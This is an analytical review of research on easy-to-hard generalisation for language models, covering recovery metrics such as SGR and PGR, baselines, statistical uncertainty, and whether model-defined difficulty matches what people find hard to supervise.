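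Burns and colleagues score their language models on questions of every difficulty, so easy questions can outweigh hard ones in the average they report. If 70% of the test questions are easy or medium, and training on easy questions raises accuracy on those by ten points but lowers it on the hard ones by two, overall accuracy rises by 6.4 points. Someone who saw only the average would think the training had helped, although it made the model worse at the hard questions the experiment is meant to test.

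In the chess experiments, models trained on easy puzzles beat the zero-shot baseline across all test puzzles. On the hard puzzles alone, they did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse.

In their main results, Hase and colleagues test only on hard questions, and they report the other test sets separately. On GSM8K, easy training looks worse than hard training when they score only the hard problems, but about equally good on the whole dataset, because it does better on the easy and medium problems. Scores on all questions have smaller margins of error because there are more questions, but they don't isolate performance on the hard ones. Kordi and colleagues report every bin separately, which shows how far an improvement extends, but the individual results are noisy. Each of their ARC bins contains 117 questions, so a single question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point.

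The researchers' own settings can also depend on the hard answers. Hase and colleagues used performance on hard test questions to choose how much text the model could write on StrategyQA and GSM8K, because they wanted to limit computation without lowering the scores. Mallen and colleagues use a stricter rule to choose which layer of a network to probe. They take the first layer whose AUROC on data like the training data, minus 0.5, is at least 95% of the best layer's AUROC minus 0.5. For example, if the best layer reaches 0.90, they use the first layer that reaches 0.88. When the training data are easy questions, the rule needs only easy answers, so a supervisor who could not check the hard ones could still apply it.

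### The floor and the ceiling

Raw accuracy on the hard set is difficult to interpret. A score of 58% could mean that training on easy questions worked well, or that the model would have scored 58% without it. Researchers therefore measure two more scores on the same hard questions, a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the model's score without training on easy questions, usually from zero-shot prompting. The ceiling is its score after training on hard questions with correct labels.

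The strong model has to be capable of learning to answer the hard questions. If it can't answer them even after training on similar ones, there is no improvement for training on easy questions to recover. The model also must not already answer nearly all of them correctly. In the experiments of Hase and colleagues, Llama-2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, scored 56% on GSM8K with eight solved examples in its prompt. One of Zhou and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models already reached 84%, so a strong model today would have so little room to improve on GSM8K that an experiment could hardly distinguish good training from bad, except perhaps on the hardest problems.

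Kordi and colleagues found that training barely changed scores on ARC, whichever difficulty bins they trained and tested on. They count this as a lack of generalisation between difficulty levels. But their models had already learned to follow instructions, and may have had little room to improve on ARC. A ceiling for each bin, meaning the score of a model trained and tested on that bin, would distinguish the two explanations. They have no ceilings because they would have had to train and test on the same questions. The nearest substitute is the score of a model trained on a neighbouring bin.

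The ceiling can also be a poor estimate of what a model can do, even when the training labels are correct. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model scored well below its zero-shot level. They had to use correct solutions written by models instead. Burns and colleagues found that their smaller models lost accuracy when the training questions were too difficult for them.

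### The share of the gap recovered

Hase and colleagues combine the three scores into the Supervision Gap Recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy-trained − zero-shot) / (hard-trained − zero-shot)

All three are scores on hard test questions. Suppose a model gets 50% zero-shot, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training. Easy training adds eight points and hard training adds ten, so the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. The SGR is 0% if easy training adds nothing, 100% if it adds as much as hard training, negative if it lowers the score, and above 100% if it adds more than hard training.

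Performance Gap Recovered, or PGR, is a similar ratio that Burns and colleagues use for weak-to-strong training:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

The numerator of the PGR is the score of the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, minus the weak model's own score. The strong ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Using the weak model's score as the floor can inflate the PGR when the strong model is already better than the weak model before training. Suppose the weak model scores 40%, and the strong model scores 50% zero-shot and 60% after training on correct labels. If the strong model still scores 50% after training on weak labels, the PGR is 50% even though the training didn't improve its score. The PGR would be zero if the floor were the strong model's zero-shot score.

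Hase and colleagues chose the zero-shot floor because their strong models did much better zero-shot than weaker models did after training. The problem also appears in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments. PGR was positive in nearly all their settings, yet some strong models trained on much weaker models' labels did worse than they had zero-shot.

A zero-shot floor has its own weakness, because it depends on how well the researcher writes the prompt. If a better prompt raises the floor in the earlier example from 50% to 55%, the SGR falls from 80% to 60%, even though both trained models' scores are unchanged.

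### When the gap is small

Suppose the unsupervised baseline scores 50%, the easy-trained model 51% and the hard-trained model 52%. The SGR is 1/2, or 50%. If the easy-trained model gains one more percentage point, the SGR rises to 2/2, or 100%. On StrategyQA's 427 hard questions, one point is about four questions, so the SGR is a poor measure of how well the model generalises when the scores are this close.

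The SGR can also mislead when training makes the model worse. If the zero-shot score is 50%, the easy-trained score 48% and the hard-trained score 49%, the SGR is (−2)/(−1), or 200%. That is a very high score for easy training, even though both kinds of training made the model worse. The trouble that Kordi and colleagues had with MATH shows that such scores can occur.

The table gives the ratios Hase and colleagues estimated for Llama-2-70b with solved examples in the prompt, along with their published 95% confidence intervals.

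| Dataset and difficulty criterion | SGR on hard questions | SGR on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.09 |
| ARC, expert rating from 1 to 3 | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |
| ARC, type of thinking required | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| MMLU, high school or college | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 1.00 ± 0.27 |
| StrategyQA, number of facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |
| GSM8K, number of steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.98 ± 0.39 |

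For ARC split by school grade, the interval runs from 0.86 to 1.06, so easy training recovered most of the gap. The MMLU estimate is 0.97, but its interval runs from 0.38 to 1.56, so easy training may have recovered less than half of the gap. The StrategyQA interval runs from −0.21 to 1.65, which is consistent with easy training recovering none of the gap or with it working much better than hard training.

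Hase and colleagues describe these results as statistically significant, but the p-values on the hard questions of MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.079, above the usual limit of 0.05. The p-values test whether the SGR differs from zero, so even a significant result would show only that easy training helped, not that it helped almost as much as hard training, which is the paper's more striking claim. The six estimates support one another to some extent, since all lie between 0.72 and 1.00, but three come from the same dataset.

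The researchers calculate the intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For each kind of training, they make a table with a row for each test question and a column for each of the five runs. They then draw rows and columns at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the SGR from the result, repeating this 100,000 times. The intervals therefore reflect the choice of both test questions and training examples.

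On GSM8K, the choice of training examples seems to add more uncertainty than the choice of test questions. Over the whole dataset, Llama-2-70b got 4.8% zero-shot and 56.2% with eight randomly chosen examples, a gap of 51 points. The interval on all questions, ± 0.39 of that gap, would be about 20 points of accuracy, and sampling 2,065 test questions accounts for only about two of them. Most of the rest probably comes from differences between the five prompts. If so, the interval would narrow with more runs but not much with more test questions.

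Mallen and colleagues adapt PGR to linear probes, using AUROC instead of accuracy. They fine-tune models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt, and to make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. In their main test, they train a probe on easy questions in Alice's prompts and use it to find the correct answers to hard questions in Bob's prompts. A probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts sets the ceiling for PGR, and one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts sets the floor.

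For most of the datasets, the floor is far below the ceiling. On a dataset about capital cities, however, the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes, so the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, gets a PGR of −0.93 there, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, only 0.04 below the floor. Other methods score as low as −8.43, or an AUROC of roughly 0.55, which is close to guessing. On a dataset about who wrote which books, the floor and ceiling are both 0.64 after rounding, and the ratios range from 5.38 to −23.80.

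Mallen and colleagues therefore average the AUROC values over datasets before they calculate the ratio. Their best method, a form of logistic regression that compares the model's activations for the two possible answers, gets a PGR of 0.75 this way. Averaging its 11 separate ratios would give only 0.27, because the ratios for the capitals and authors datasets are −1.03 and −2.76.

Reporting a difference between scores avoids dividing by a small number. Kordi and colleagues report how many points each bin gains or loses compared with zero-shot. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a paper on training models for deductive reasoning, subtracts accuracy on difficulties beyond the training range from accuracy on those within it. That difference is more stable than a ratio but harder to attribute to training, because the paper's models generally do worse on harder problems even zero-shot. Publishing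 the three scores behind an SGR lets readers see both the ratio and the size of the gap it came from.

### Mixed difficulty and answer format

The score after training on hard questions is the ceiling, which shows whether a low score after easy training reflects the training or the model's limits. It cannot show whether both training sets are too narrow. If easy and hard training each give 55% and the floor is lower, the SGR is 100%, even if training on a mixture of difficulties would have given 60%. Training on a mixture of the same size reveals this. Burns and colleagues make this comparison in their chess experiment, using a sample of puzzles of every rating.

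Li and colleagues make a similar comparison for a student model that learns mathematics from a teacher model. Their very easy training set is GSM8K, and their very hard one contains problems rated above 8 on a 1-to-9 scale. Models trained on either extreme generally do worse than models trained on a more varied collection. However, the three training sets come from different datasets, so they differ in more than their range of difficulty.

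Solved examples may also help by showing a model how to answer. A pretrained model without instruction training may have learned the answer to a multiple-choice question but fail to pick it because the prompt doesn't make the task clear. Hase and colleagues test this with prompts that have the right format but require almost no knowledge. One question is which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow, with the answer "cheese". Another is whether the sky is green when it's sunny. They had ChatGPT write 50 such questions in the style of MMLU and 40 in the style of StrategyQA.

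Hase and colleagues compared these prompts with easy and hard ones on two models, Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7b. Every prompt had the same format, but accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples. In three of the four comparisons, the best prompt was significantly better than the others. On StrategyQA, Llama-2-70b gained nothing from hard examples when it answered without writing out its reasoning. They conclude that format alone does not explain their results.

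This shows that the content of the examples matters, but format could still account for part of the gain. Suppose a model scores 50% zero-shot, 56% with format-only examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones. The SGR is 80%, but six of the eight points gained from easy examples come from the format. Measured from the format-only score, easy examples recover two of the four remaining points, or 50%. The trivial questions in the format-only prompt also have correct answers, so they may encourage accurate answers as well as showing the format. A stricter control would keep the format and assign the answers at random.

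The format matters most where zero-shot accuracy is suspiciously low. Llama-2-70b's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 4.8% to 56.2% with eight examples. That is too few to have taught it so much arithmetic, and much of the gain probably came from learning how to set out a solution and state the final number. Hase and colleagues ran no format-only test on GSM8K, so the SGR for that dataset may largely measure how well easy problems teach the layout of an answer. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* reports the fraction of correctly formatted answers separately from accuracy, so readers can tell when a model failed on format.

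## What experiments on easy-to-hard splits found

Published conclusions about easy-to-hard generalisation range from very favourable to discouraging. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models learn almost as much about hard questions from easy examples as from hard ones, and suggested that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. Kordi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that training on easy questions gives no consistent improvement on much harder ones. The two teams used different models, difficulty criteria, training methods and baselines, so their data conflict less than their conclusions.

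### Chess puzzles and language tasks

In the oldest of these experiments, from 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles rated below a cut-off and tested them on puzzles of every rating. With cut-offs of 900 and 1,200, the models often beat their zero-shot scores on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. What they learned therefore carried over to some puzzles harder than any in their training set, but not to the hard set of puzzles rated above 2,000.

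The ratings may even make the models look more capable than they are. They measure how hard people find a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, but the models had to predict only the first move, which can be fairly obvious in a highly rated puzzle.

In the language tasks, test accuracy generally rose as the researchers allowed harder questions into the training set. The number of questions and the accuracy of the labels stayed the same, so the harder questions must have been more useful. Smaller models benefited only until the questions exceeded their capacity. Large models often did well even when trained only on easy questions. Burns and colleagues conclude that easy-to-hard generalisation is not trivial even when all the labels are correct.

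Results were better when GPT-4 judged which questions were easy. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% by this measure generalised well, and accuracy rose more steeply with model size than in the weak-to-strong experiments. The researchers call these results preliminary and say noisy ratings from GPT-4 could explain them, since the easy set would then contain many hard questions and the test would be less demanding than it looks.

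In one of their weak-to-strong tests, the researchers selected training examples with a method a real supervisor could copy. They kept only the 5 to 20% of examples in each class on which the small supervisor was most confident, and trained the strong model on the supervisor's labels for those. This helped when about 60% of the supervisor's labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80% were. A probable reason is that discarding the uncertain examples removes most of the harder questions along with wrong labels, and above a certain label accuracy, losing the harder questions cancels the benefit of removing wrong labels.

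### Ten easy examples

Most of Hase and colleagues' results come from Llama-2-70b, which had not been trained to follow instructions. With easy examples in the prompt, its SGR on hard questions ranged from 72% to 100%, although most estimates are imprecise. The SGR also stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA when the researchers fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. On MMLU, it was close to 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

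The accuracies behind these ratios differ a lot between datasets. Examples of mixed difficulty raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8% on ARC, from 48.3% to 56.8% on the MMLU science questions, and from 62.4% to 72.9% on StrategyQA. On ARC's hard questions, the accuracies after easy, medium and hard examples were within 0.2 percentage points of one another under each of three difficulty criteria. The difficulty of the examples mattered more on the hard GSM8K problems, where the model got 23.7% correct after easy examples and 28.2% after hard ones.

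The SGR on MMLU's college questions was 97% with high-school examples. When the researchers widened the gap by taking their examples from ARC instead, it fell to 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones. The change of dataset may explain part of the first drop, but it cannot explain the second, since both the 8th-grade and 3rd-grade examples came from ARC.

That second drop is small in accuracy, though. If the gap between floor and ceiling on college questions is similar to the 8.5 points for MMLU as a whole, 17 points of SGR correspond to about 1.4 points of accuracy, or nine of the 603 college questions. Chance could easily produce that difference. The recovery of about half the gap with 3rd-grade examples is more remarkable than the decline, but it is uncertain for the same reason.

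### Eliciting what the model already knows

Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples elicit knowledge and skills from pretraining, largely regardless of how hard the examples are. A pretrained model predicts how a text continues, and in ordinary text the words after a question may be a wrong answer, a joke or another question. A list of questions with correct answers makes another correct answer the most likely continuation. On this account, the examples only have to show that the text is a list of correctly answered questions, and easy ones can do that as well as hard ones.

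Hase and colleagues also suggest that training may lead the model to answer from an internal representation of whether a statement is true, which should work the same way for easy and hard statements. Their experiments measure only the model's answers, so they don't test this directly. Mallen and colleagues' probes come closer to doing so, because their models answer falsely when given a cue.

Earlier models seem to have depended more on hard examples. As Hase and colleagues recount, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) found that BERT, a much smaller language model, learned commonsense reasoning better from hard data than from easy data. Fu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 models did better on StrategyQA and GSM8K with complex examples in the prompt than with simple ones. If easy examples work by drawing out knowledge a model already has, they should work better for a model that learned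 more in pretraining.

Easy examples can't elicit a skill the model lacks, and the models in the chess experiment may have lacked the skill to solve hard puzzles. Training on fifty thousand puzzles can teach a model new skills as well as elicit old ones, and what the models learned from easy puzzles apparently suited puzzles of similar difficulty. Ten examples in a prompt don't change the weights, so they can't cause this specialisation.

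Memorisation could also explain these results. Hase and colleagues could not verify that the test questions were absent from the models' pretraining data. If Llama-2-70b had memorised answers to hard questions, easy examples might have led it to reproduce them, and the SGR would have been just as high.

### When easy data are better than hard data

If easy examples are nearly as useful as hard ones, a supervisor with a limited budget may do better with easy ones. Hase and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on Llama-2-70b's activations, using 10 to 320 examples. When hard examples cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same amount on easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

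When hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones, training on easy data worked better on MMLU than training on hard data once at least 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A 20% error rate is realistic for the most difficult questions. Hase and colleagues cite an estimate that experts answer at most 72% of GPQA's questions correctly, an error rate of at least 28%. But a 10% error rate is high for easy questions. If a supervisor labels nearly all the easy questions correctly but makes many mistakes on the hard ones, easy data should have a larger advantage than it does under the two-to-one assumption.

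The researchers set these error rates themselves, and real mistakes may do more damage. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the question, which makes them much harder to correct for than errors spread evenly over the dataset. Random errors partly cancel out, but a strong model can learn a consistent misconception.

### Writing solutions and judging them

Sun and colleagues asked whether judging solutions transfers to hard problems better than solving does. They used Llemma, a 2023 open model for mathematics, in versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters. On levels 1 to 3 of MATH, they trained generators to write solutions and evaluators, usually called reward models, to score them.

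Training without hard problems lowered the generators' scores fairly little. After fine-tuning on MetaMATH, a collection of solutions written by ChatGPT, the larger model solved 35.4% of 500 test problems when trained on all five difficulty levels and 32.2% when trained on only the easy ones. The smaller model solved 31.4% and 30.0%, respectively. With PRM800K, a collection of lower-quality solutions from an early GPT-4 model, the difference was less than one percentage point for both sizes. Sun and colleagues suspect that poor solutions teach mainly the format, which models can learn as well from easy problems as from hard ones. All these scores cover the whole test set, so they don't measure performance on the hard problems alone.

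An outcome reward model scores the correctness of a whole solution, and a process reward model scores each step. The researchers used these scores for weighted voting, in which the generator writes many solutions to a problem, the scores of solutions with the same final answer are added together, and the answer with the highest total is chosen. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while two give 15 and score 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15, by 1.7 to 0.6.

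Selecting answers with evaluators trained only on easy problems was more accurate than majority voting, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems (levels 4 and 5) than on the easy ones (levels 1 to 3). The comparison is fair because both methods used the same solutions. At its best, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the whole test set, using 1,024 solutions per problem.

The researchers found a similar effect in programming. They trained Code Llama models to write and judge programs using only the introductory problems in APPS, a dataset of coding tasks. On 300 harder, job-interview-style problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 3.3% when it wrote one program and 10.7% when the evaluator chose the best of 16. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from none to three.

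One reason for the difference is that a long solution can consist of steps that are individually easy to check. If a generator gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes three steps correctly in 73% of attempts but ten steps in only 35%. The generator also has to find a route to the answer, while an evaluator is given one and only has to find where it goes wrong. The evaluator can help even if it makes mistakes, as long as it tends to score correct solutions higher. Training on easy problems may teach this kind of checking quite well.

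*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) supports part of this argument. It calls a reward model a verifier if it scores every correct response higher than every incorrect one by some minimum margin, and argues that a model can learn to do this without learning to produce correct responses. Its test task is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits each point once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route is simple, but finding one can be very hard. The result concerns verification and generation on the same task, and doesn't establish that a verifier trained on easy cases works on hard ones. Some hard questions also have no answer that someone can check step by step.

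Sun and colleagues then used their evaluators as the reward in reinforcement learning, which let a generator practise on hard problems without access to the answers. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the published percentages converted into numbers of problems. PPO and DPO both train a model to produce higher-scoring solutions. Every row after the first starts from the fine-tuned model in the first row.

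| Training after MetaMATH levels 1 to 3 | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 39 |
| PPO on easy problems, final answers only | 121 | 40 |
| PPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 128 | 42 |
| DPO on easy problems, with the evaluator | 128 | 42 |
| DPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 118 | 28 |

The best models solved 34.0% of the test set, one point more than the previous best reinforcement-learning result, which had used training data from all levels. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that easy supervision can beat full supervision. But 23 of the 26 additional correct answers were on easy problems. A gain of three hard problems out of 262 could easily be due to chance, and DPO models did worse on hard problems when their training included them. The re-ranking experiments are much better evidence that evaluators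 transfer from easy problems to hard ones. Answers to hard problems also somewhat influenced the reinforcement learning, because the researchers chose when to stop training the models by their accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels.

### Gains that fade with distance

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on a single IRT bin. They used ARC, GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, along with BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries.

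Gains over zero-shot accuracy were usually largest in bins close to the training bin, then shrank with distance and eventually turned into losses. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest bin improved on neighbouring bins, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Training on hard questions also often failed to generalise to easy ones. On BBH, models trained on the hardest bins did worse on easy questions than they had zero-shot.

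Results were better on GSM8K for the Qwen models, which showed moderate transfer between bins, but the Llama models showed hardly any. The general pattern was similar for small and large models, so Kordi and colleagues attributed it to the data rather than to a lack of model capacity.

The mathematics results have two limitations. All the MATH problems came from level 5, so even the easiest bin consisted of problems that Sun and colleagues would have put in their hard set. The models also had only 256 tokens for each answer, which is short for a worked solution to a competition problem, so some failures in the hard bins may have been unfinished answers.

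Kordi and colleagues also review earlier studies, whose results disagree. Ding and colleagues (2024) found that training transfers best to questions of similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that hard data made a model's performance on similar questions more consistent than easy data did.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that this kind of training works poorly on problems that the model rarely solves even in several attempts. A model trained on hard questions may therefore set too low a ceiling for an easy-to-hard experiment. Easy training can then recover the whole gap just because hard training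 achieved so little.

In experiments with GRPO, however, training on hard questions has tended to work better. Kordi and colleagues report that Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found consistently better results from training on the hardest examples than from training on all of them, and minimal gains from easy examples. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on one MATH level at a time. Models trained on hard levels did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy levels struggled with hard ones. Their average scores across all five levels were almost identical, so the average alone would have hidden this difference.

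The experiment may exaggerate how badly easy training transfers. For each level, Chen and colleagues compared the other models with the one trained on that level, which was tested on the same problems it had trained on. In a second comparison, they used a separate test set with equal numbers of problems from each level, and models trained on levels 4 and 5 again had the best average. However, they selected the best version of each model by its score on that test set. There was also little to gain from any of this training. Using the whole MATH training set raised the smaller model's score from 62.2% to 64.6% and the larger one's from 68.8% to 74.0%.

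*POPE* tested whether training on easy and hard problems together helps a model make progress on the hard ones. Adding a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on a hard problem, but progress remained slow. The paper attributes this to interference, in which learning on some problems holds back learning on others. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examines hard problems on which a model seemed to improve very little in earlier training, even though it occasionally solved them. It finds that the model does improve on these problems, at about a third of the rate for other problems, and that which problems fall into this group depends heavily on how researchers construct it.

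Easy training did better in a planning experiment. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 tasks up to a fixed level of complexity, then tested them on more complex tasks of the same kind, such as plans with more steps. Accuracy on the hard tasks improved with every training method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO worked best. Extra steps are a narrow kind of difficulty, since a longer plan may use the same procedure as a short one, whereas a college physics question can require facts that appear in no school question.

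In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step. Li and colleagues trained students on three sets of 25,000 problems: one that the teacher solved in all four attempts, one that it never solved, and one chosen at random. The three sets produced nearly the same accuracy on six mathematics tests, some at olympiad level. Even training on the grade-school problems in GSM8K gave more than 80% of the improvement from the random set.

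Sorting by the student's ability made little difference either. In one pair of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 41.4% whether it trained on all problems, only on those it always solved, or only on those it never solved. Leaving out only the problems it had mastered raised the average to 42.0%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning and not its answers to particular problems. This resembles the elicitation account, but the supervision is quite different from an answer key. The teacher gives feedback on every token, so the student can learn even from a failed solution, whereas GRPO in the other experiments rewards only correct final answers. Distillation of this kind also requires a supervisor that reasons better than the student, but easy-to-hard splits imitate a situation in which people supervise a model more capable than themselves.

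None of these newer studies repeats Hase and colleagues' comparison on a leading model from 2026. Kordi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all trained models with at most 14 billion parameters. Repeating the comparison with examples in the prompt would not require access to a model's weights, but it would need harder datasets than ARC or GSM8K.

### Why the conclusions differ

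The table summarises the main experiments.

| Study | Models | Source of difficulty labels | Training | Comparison | Effect of easy training on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Pretrained | People's attempts | Fine-tuning | Zero-shot, other training sets | None, or slightly negative |
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly pretrained | Mostly people | Mostly examples in the prompt | Zero-shot and hard-trained | Nearly as good as hard training |
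| Sun and colleagues, evaluators | Pretrained on mathematics | MATH levels | Fine-tuning | Majority voting | Better choice among solutions |
| Kordi and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Thousands of models | Fine-tuning | Zero-shot | Weak, often negative at a distance |
| Chen and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | MATH levels | GRPO | Models trained on each level | Weak |

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the difficulty criterion. They argue that human labels don't isolate what is hard for a model, so a split based on them leaves questions of similar difficulty on both sides. This could explain some of the favourable results, but the results don't consistently match the criterion used. Hase and colleagues also found high SGR values when smaller models determined the difficulty. Transfer was poor in Chen and colleagues' experiment and on the hardest chess puzzles, even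 though both relied on human difficulty labels.

The distance in difficulty between the easy and hard examples explains more. Transfer weakened with distance in chess, in Kordi and colleagues' difficulty bins and, less certainly, when Hase and colleagues trained on 3rd-grade instead of 8th-grade examples. A study with two or three broad levels mixes short and long distances, so it will usually show stronger transfer than one that reports the longest distance separately. Distance can't explain everything, though. Third-grade and college science are far apart, yet training on easy examples seems to have recovered about half the performance gap.

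Instruction tuning already teaches a model to answer questions, which raises its zero-shot baseline and leaves less for training on easy examples to elicit.

On ARC, the difficulty of the training data made almost no difference for either Hase and colleagues or Kordi and colleagues, but this one result can lead to two conclusions. Llama-2-70b had a few points to gain from training on any correct examples, so training on easy ones recovered the whole gap. The newer models gained almost nothing even from training on neighbouring difficulty bins, probably because they had little left to gain, so calling this a failure to generalise is misleading.

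The MMLU-Pro results are the strongest evidence in the paper that the difficulty of training questions matters. Training on nearby bins improved the model's scores, so it had room to improve, but training on the easiest bin did not produce this improvement on the hard questions. However, the bins may also differ in subject, because Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty alone.

The training method probably accounts for many of the losses. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can damage abilities it already has. In an extreme example from Chen and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on MATH's questions and answers, without worked reasoning, cut the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 62.2% to 17.2%. The training and test problems came from the dataset's standard split, so a difference in difficulty could not have caused the drop. Most of Kordi and colleagues' results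 show no damage on that scale, but even a small loss of this kind could turn a weak gain into a net loss. The planning experiment also fits this explanation, since ordinary fine-tuning was the only method that failed to improve performance on hard tasks.

Measuring how well models do on hard questions after training on other hard questions would help separate these explanations. Each of MMLU-Pro's ten bins is large enough to split into a training half and a test half, so researchers could train on each bin in turn and test on all ten. If training on hard questions doesn't help with other hard questions either, then the model has nothing to gain from training or the training doesn't work. If it does help, and training on easy questions doesn't, then the skill fails to transfer from easy questions to hard ones.

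Repeating the experiments with examples in the prompt as well as with fine-tuning would show whether the losses come from changes to the weights. If they do, easy examples in the prompt should not push accuracy on distant bins below zero-shot accuracy. Comparing the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of one model would show how much of the benefit is elicitation that instruction tuning has already provided. Researchers could then test the difficulty criterion by dividing the same questions by educational level instead of IRT difficulty, keeping the size and subject balance of the training sets the same.

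## Whether questions hard for a small model are hard for people

Researchers who sort questions by whether a small model answers them correctly are using the model's mistakes as a substitute for a person's. The results apply to human supervision only if people can answer most of the easy questions correctly and struggle with most of the hard ones. This may not be true, because language models fail at some things people find simple, such as counting, and have read far more than any person.

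### Answering, labelling and checking

A "hard" question may be hard to answer, hard to label reliably, or hard to check once somebody has proposed an answer. For example, working out by hand whether 8,051 is prime is slow, because it means trying one prime after another and the first that divides it is 83, the 23rd prime. People paid to label hundreds of such numbers quickly would probably try only 2, 3, 5 and 7 and then mark 8,051 as prime, so their labels would agree but be wrong. With a calculator and a few minutes per number, the same people would get it right.

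How hard an answer is to check depends on what it includes. If the question is whether 8051 is prime, anyone can confirm "no, because it equals 83 × 97" with one multiplication, but checking a bare "no" takes as much work as answering the question.

An easy-to-hard split needs easy questions that people can label reliably and hard questions whose answers they can't check. A small model's mistake on a question doesn't show that people can't check the answer.

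Hase and colleagues define difficulty by people's ability to label a question correctly. They say this may be hard because only specialists can solve the problem, because solving it takes a long time, or because people remain unsure of their solution. People with similar expertise may also disagree, even though they accept that there is a right answer. The methods experts know may be expensive or unreliable, such as running an experiment.

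### What the human measures record

No single measure covers all of these, so researchers use whatever information comes with a dataset.

| Measure | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| School level | The grade or course that the question belongs to | ARC, MMLU |
| Expert rating | Annotators' overall judgement, from 1 to 3 | ARC |
| Type of thinking | Annotators' judgement, on a scale from remembering to evaluating | ARC |
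| Number of steps | Solutions or lists of facts that people wrote | GSM8K, StrategyQA |
| Length | A count of words or characters in the question or answer | Most datasets |
| Chess Elo | The results of people's attempts | Chess puzzles |

Only the chess ratings are based on whether people succeeded. The other difficulty measures are judgements about a question or counts of its features, and they can fail to match how many people would answer it correctly.

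Mallen and colleagues measure difficulty in several of their datasets by features of the subject matter. Questions about a city count as harder if its population is smaller, and questions about a book's author count as harder if the book has fewer ratings on Goodreads. For addition, difficulty is the size of the smaller number. These are reasonable guesses about what both people and models find hard, since both come across famous cities and books more often. But a question that counts as hard can still be easy for a person. For example, one dataset asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, and someone who recognises a village's name as German can answer at once.

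### Difficulty as the number of people who can judge

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) define a task's difficulty by how many English-speaking people can evaluate it, which is closer to what a hard set requires. They don't report any counts, so the ordering rests on their judgement.

The researchers trained reward models, based on the 30-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-30B, to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better. They made six pairs of easy and hard datasets, covering general instructions, school science, mathematics, programming, logic puzzles about rankings, and Raven's matrices, which are visual pattern puzzles from intelligence tests. An undergraduate who checked samples from two of the easy sets agreed with 22 of 23 labels for general instructions and all 24 for mathematics. This supports the assumption that people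 can label the easy examples, but the undergraduate checked none of the hard sets.

After training on easy Raven's matrices, the model scored 75% on much harder ones. Clymer and colleagues call this figure accuracy in one place and elicitation in another. Elicitation is accuracy divided by capability, and they estimate capability by training the model on the hard examples. Accuracy and elicitation are almost equal when capability is close to 100%, as it was for most of their datasets.

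They also measure how much the easy training helped:

differential elicitation = (easy-trained − zero-shot) / capability

Here the zero-shot method picks the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. Standard fine-tuning on the easy examples scored 0.18 for general instructions and −0.06 for programming, where the negative score means the training did slight harm.

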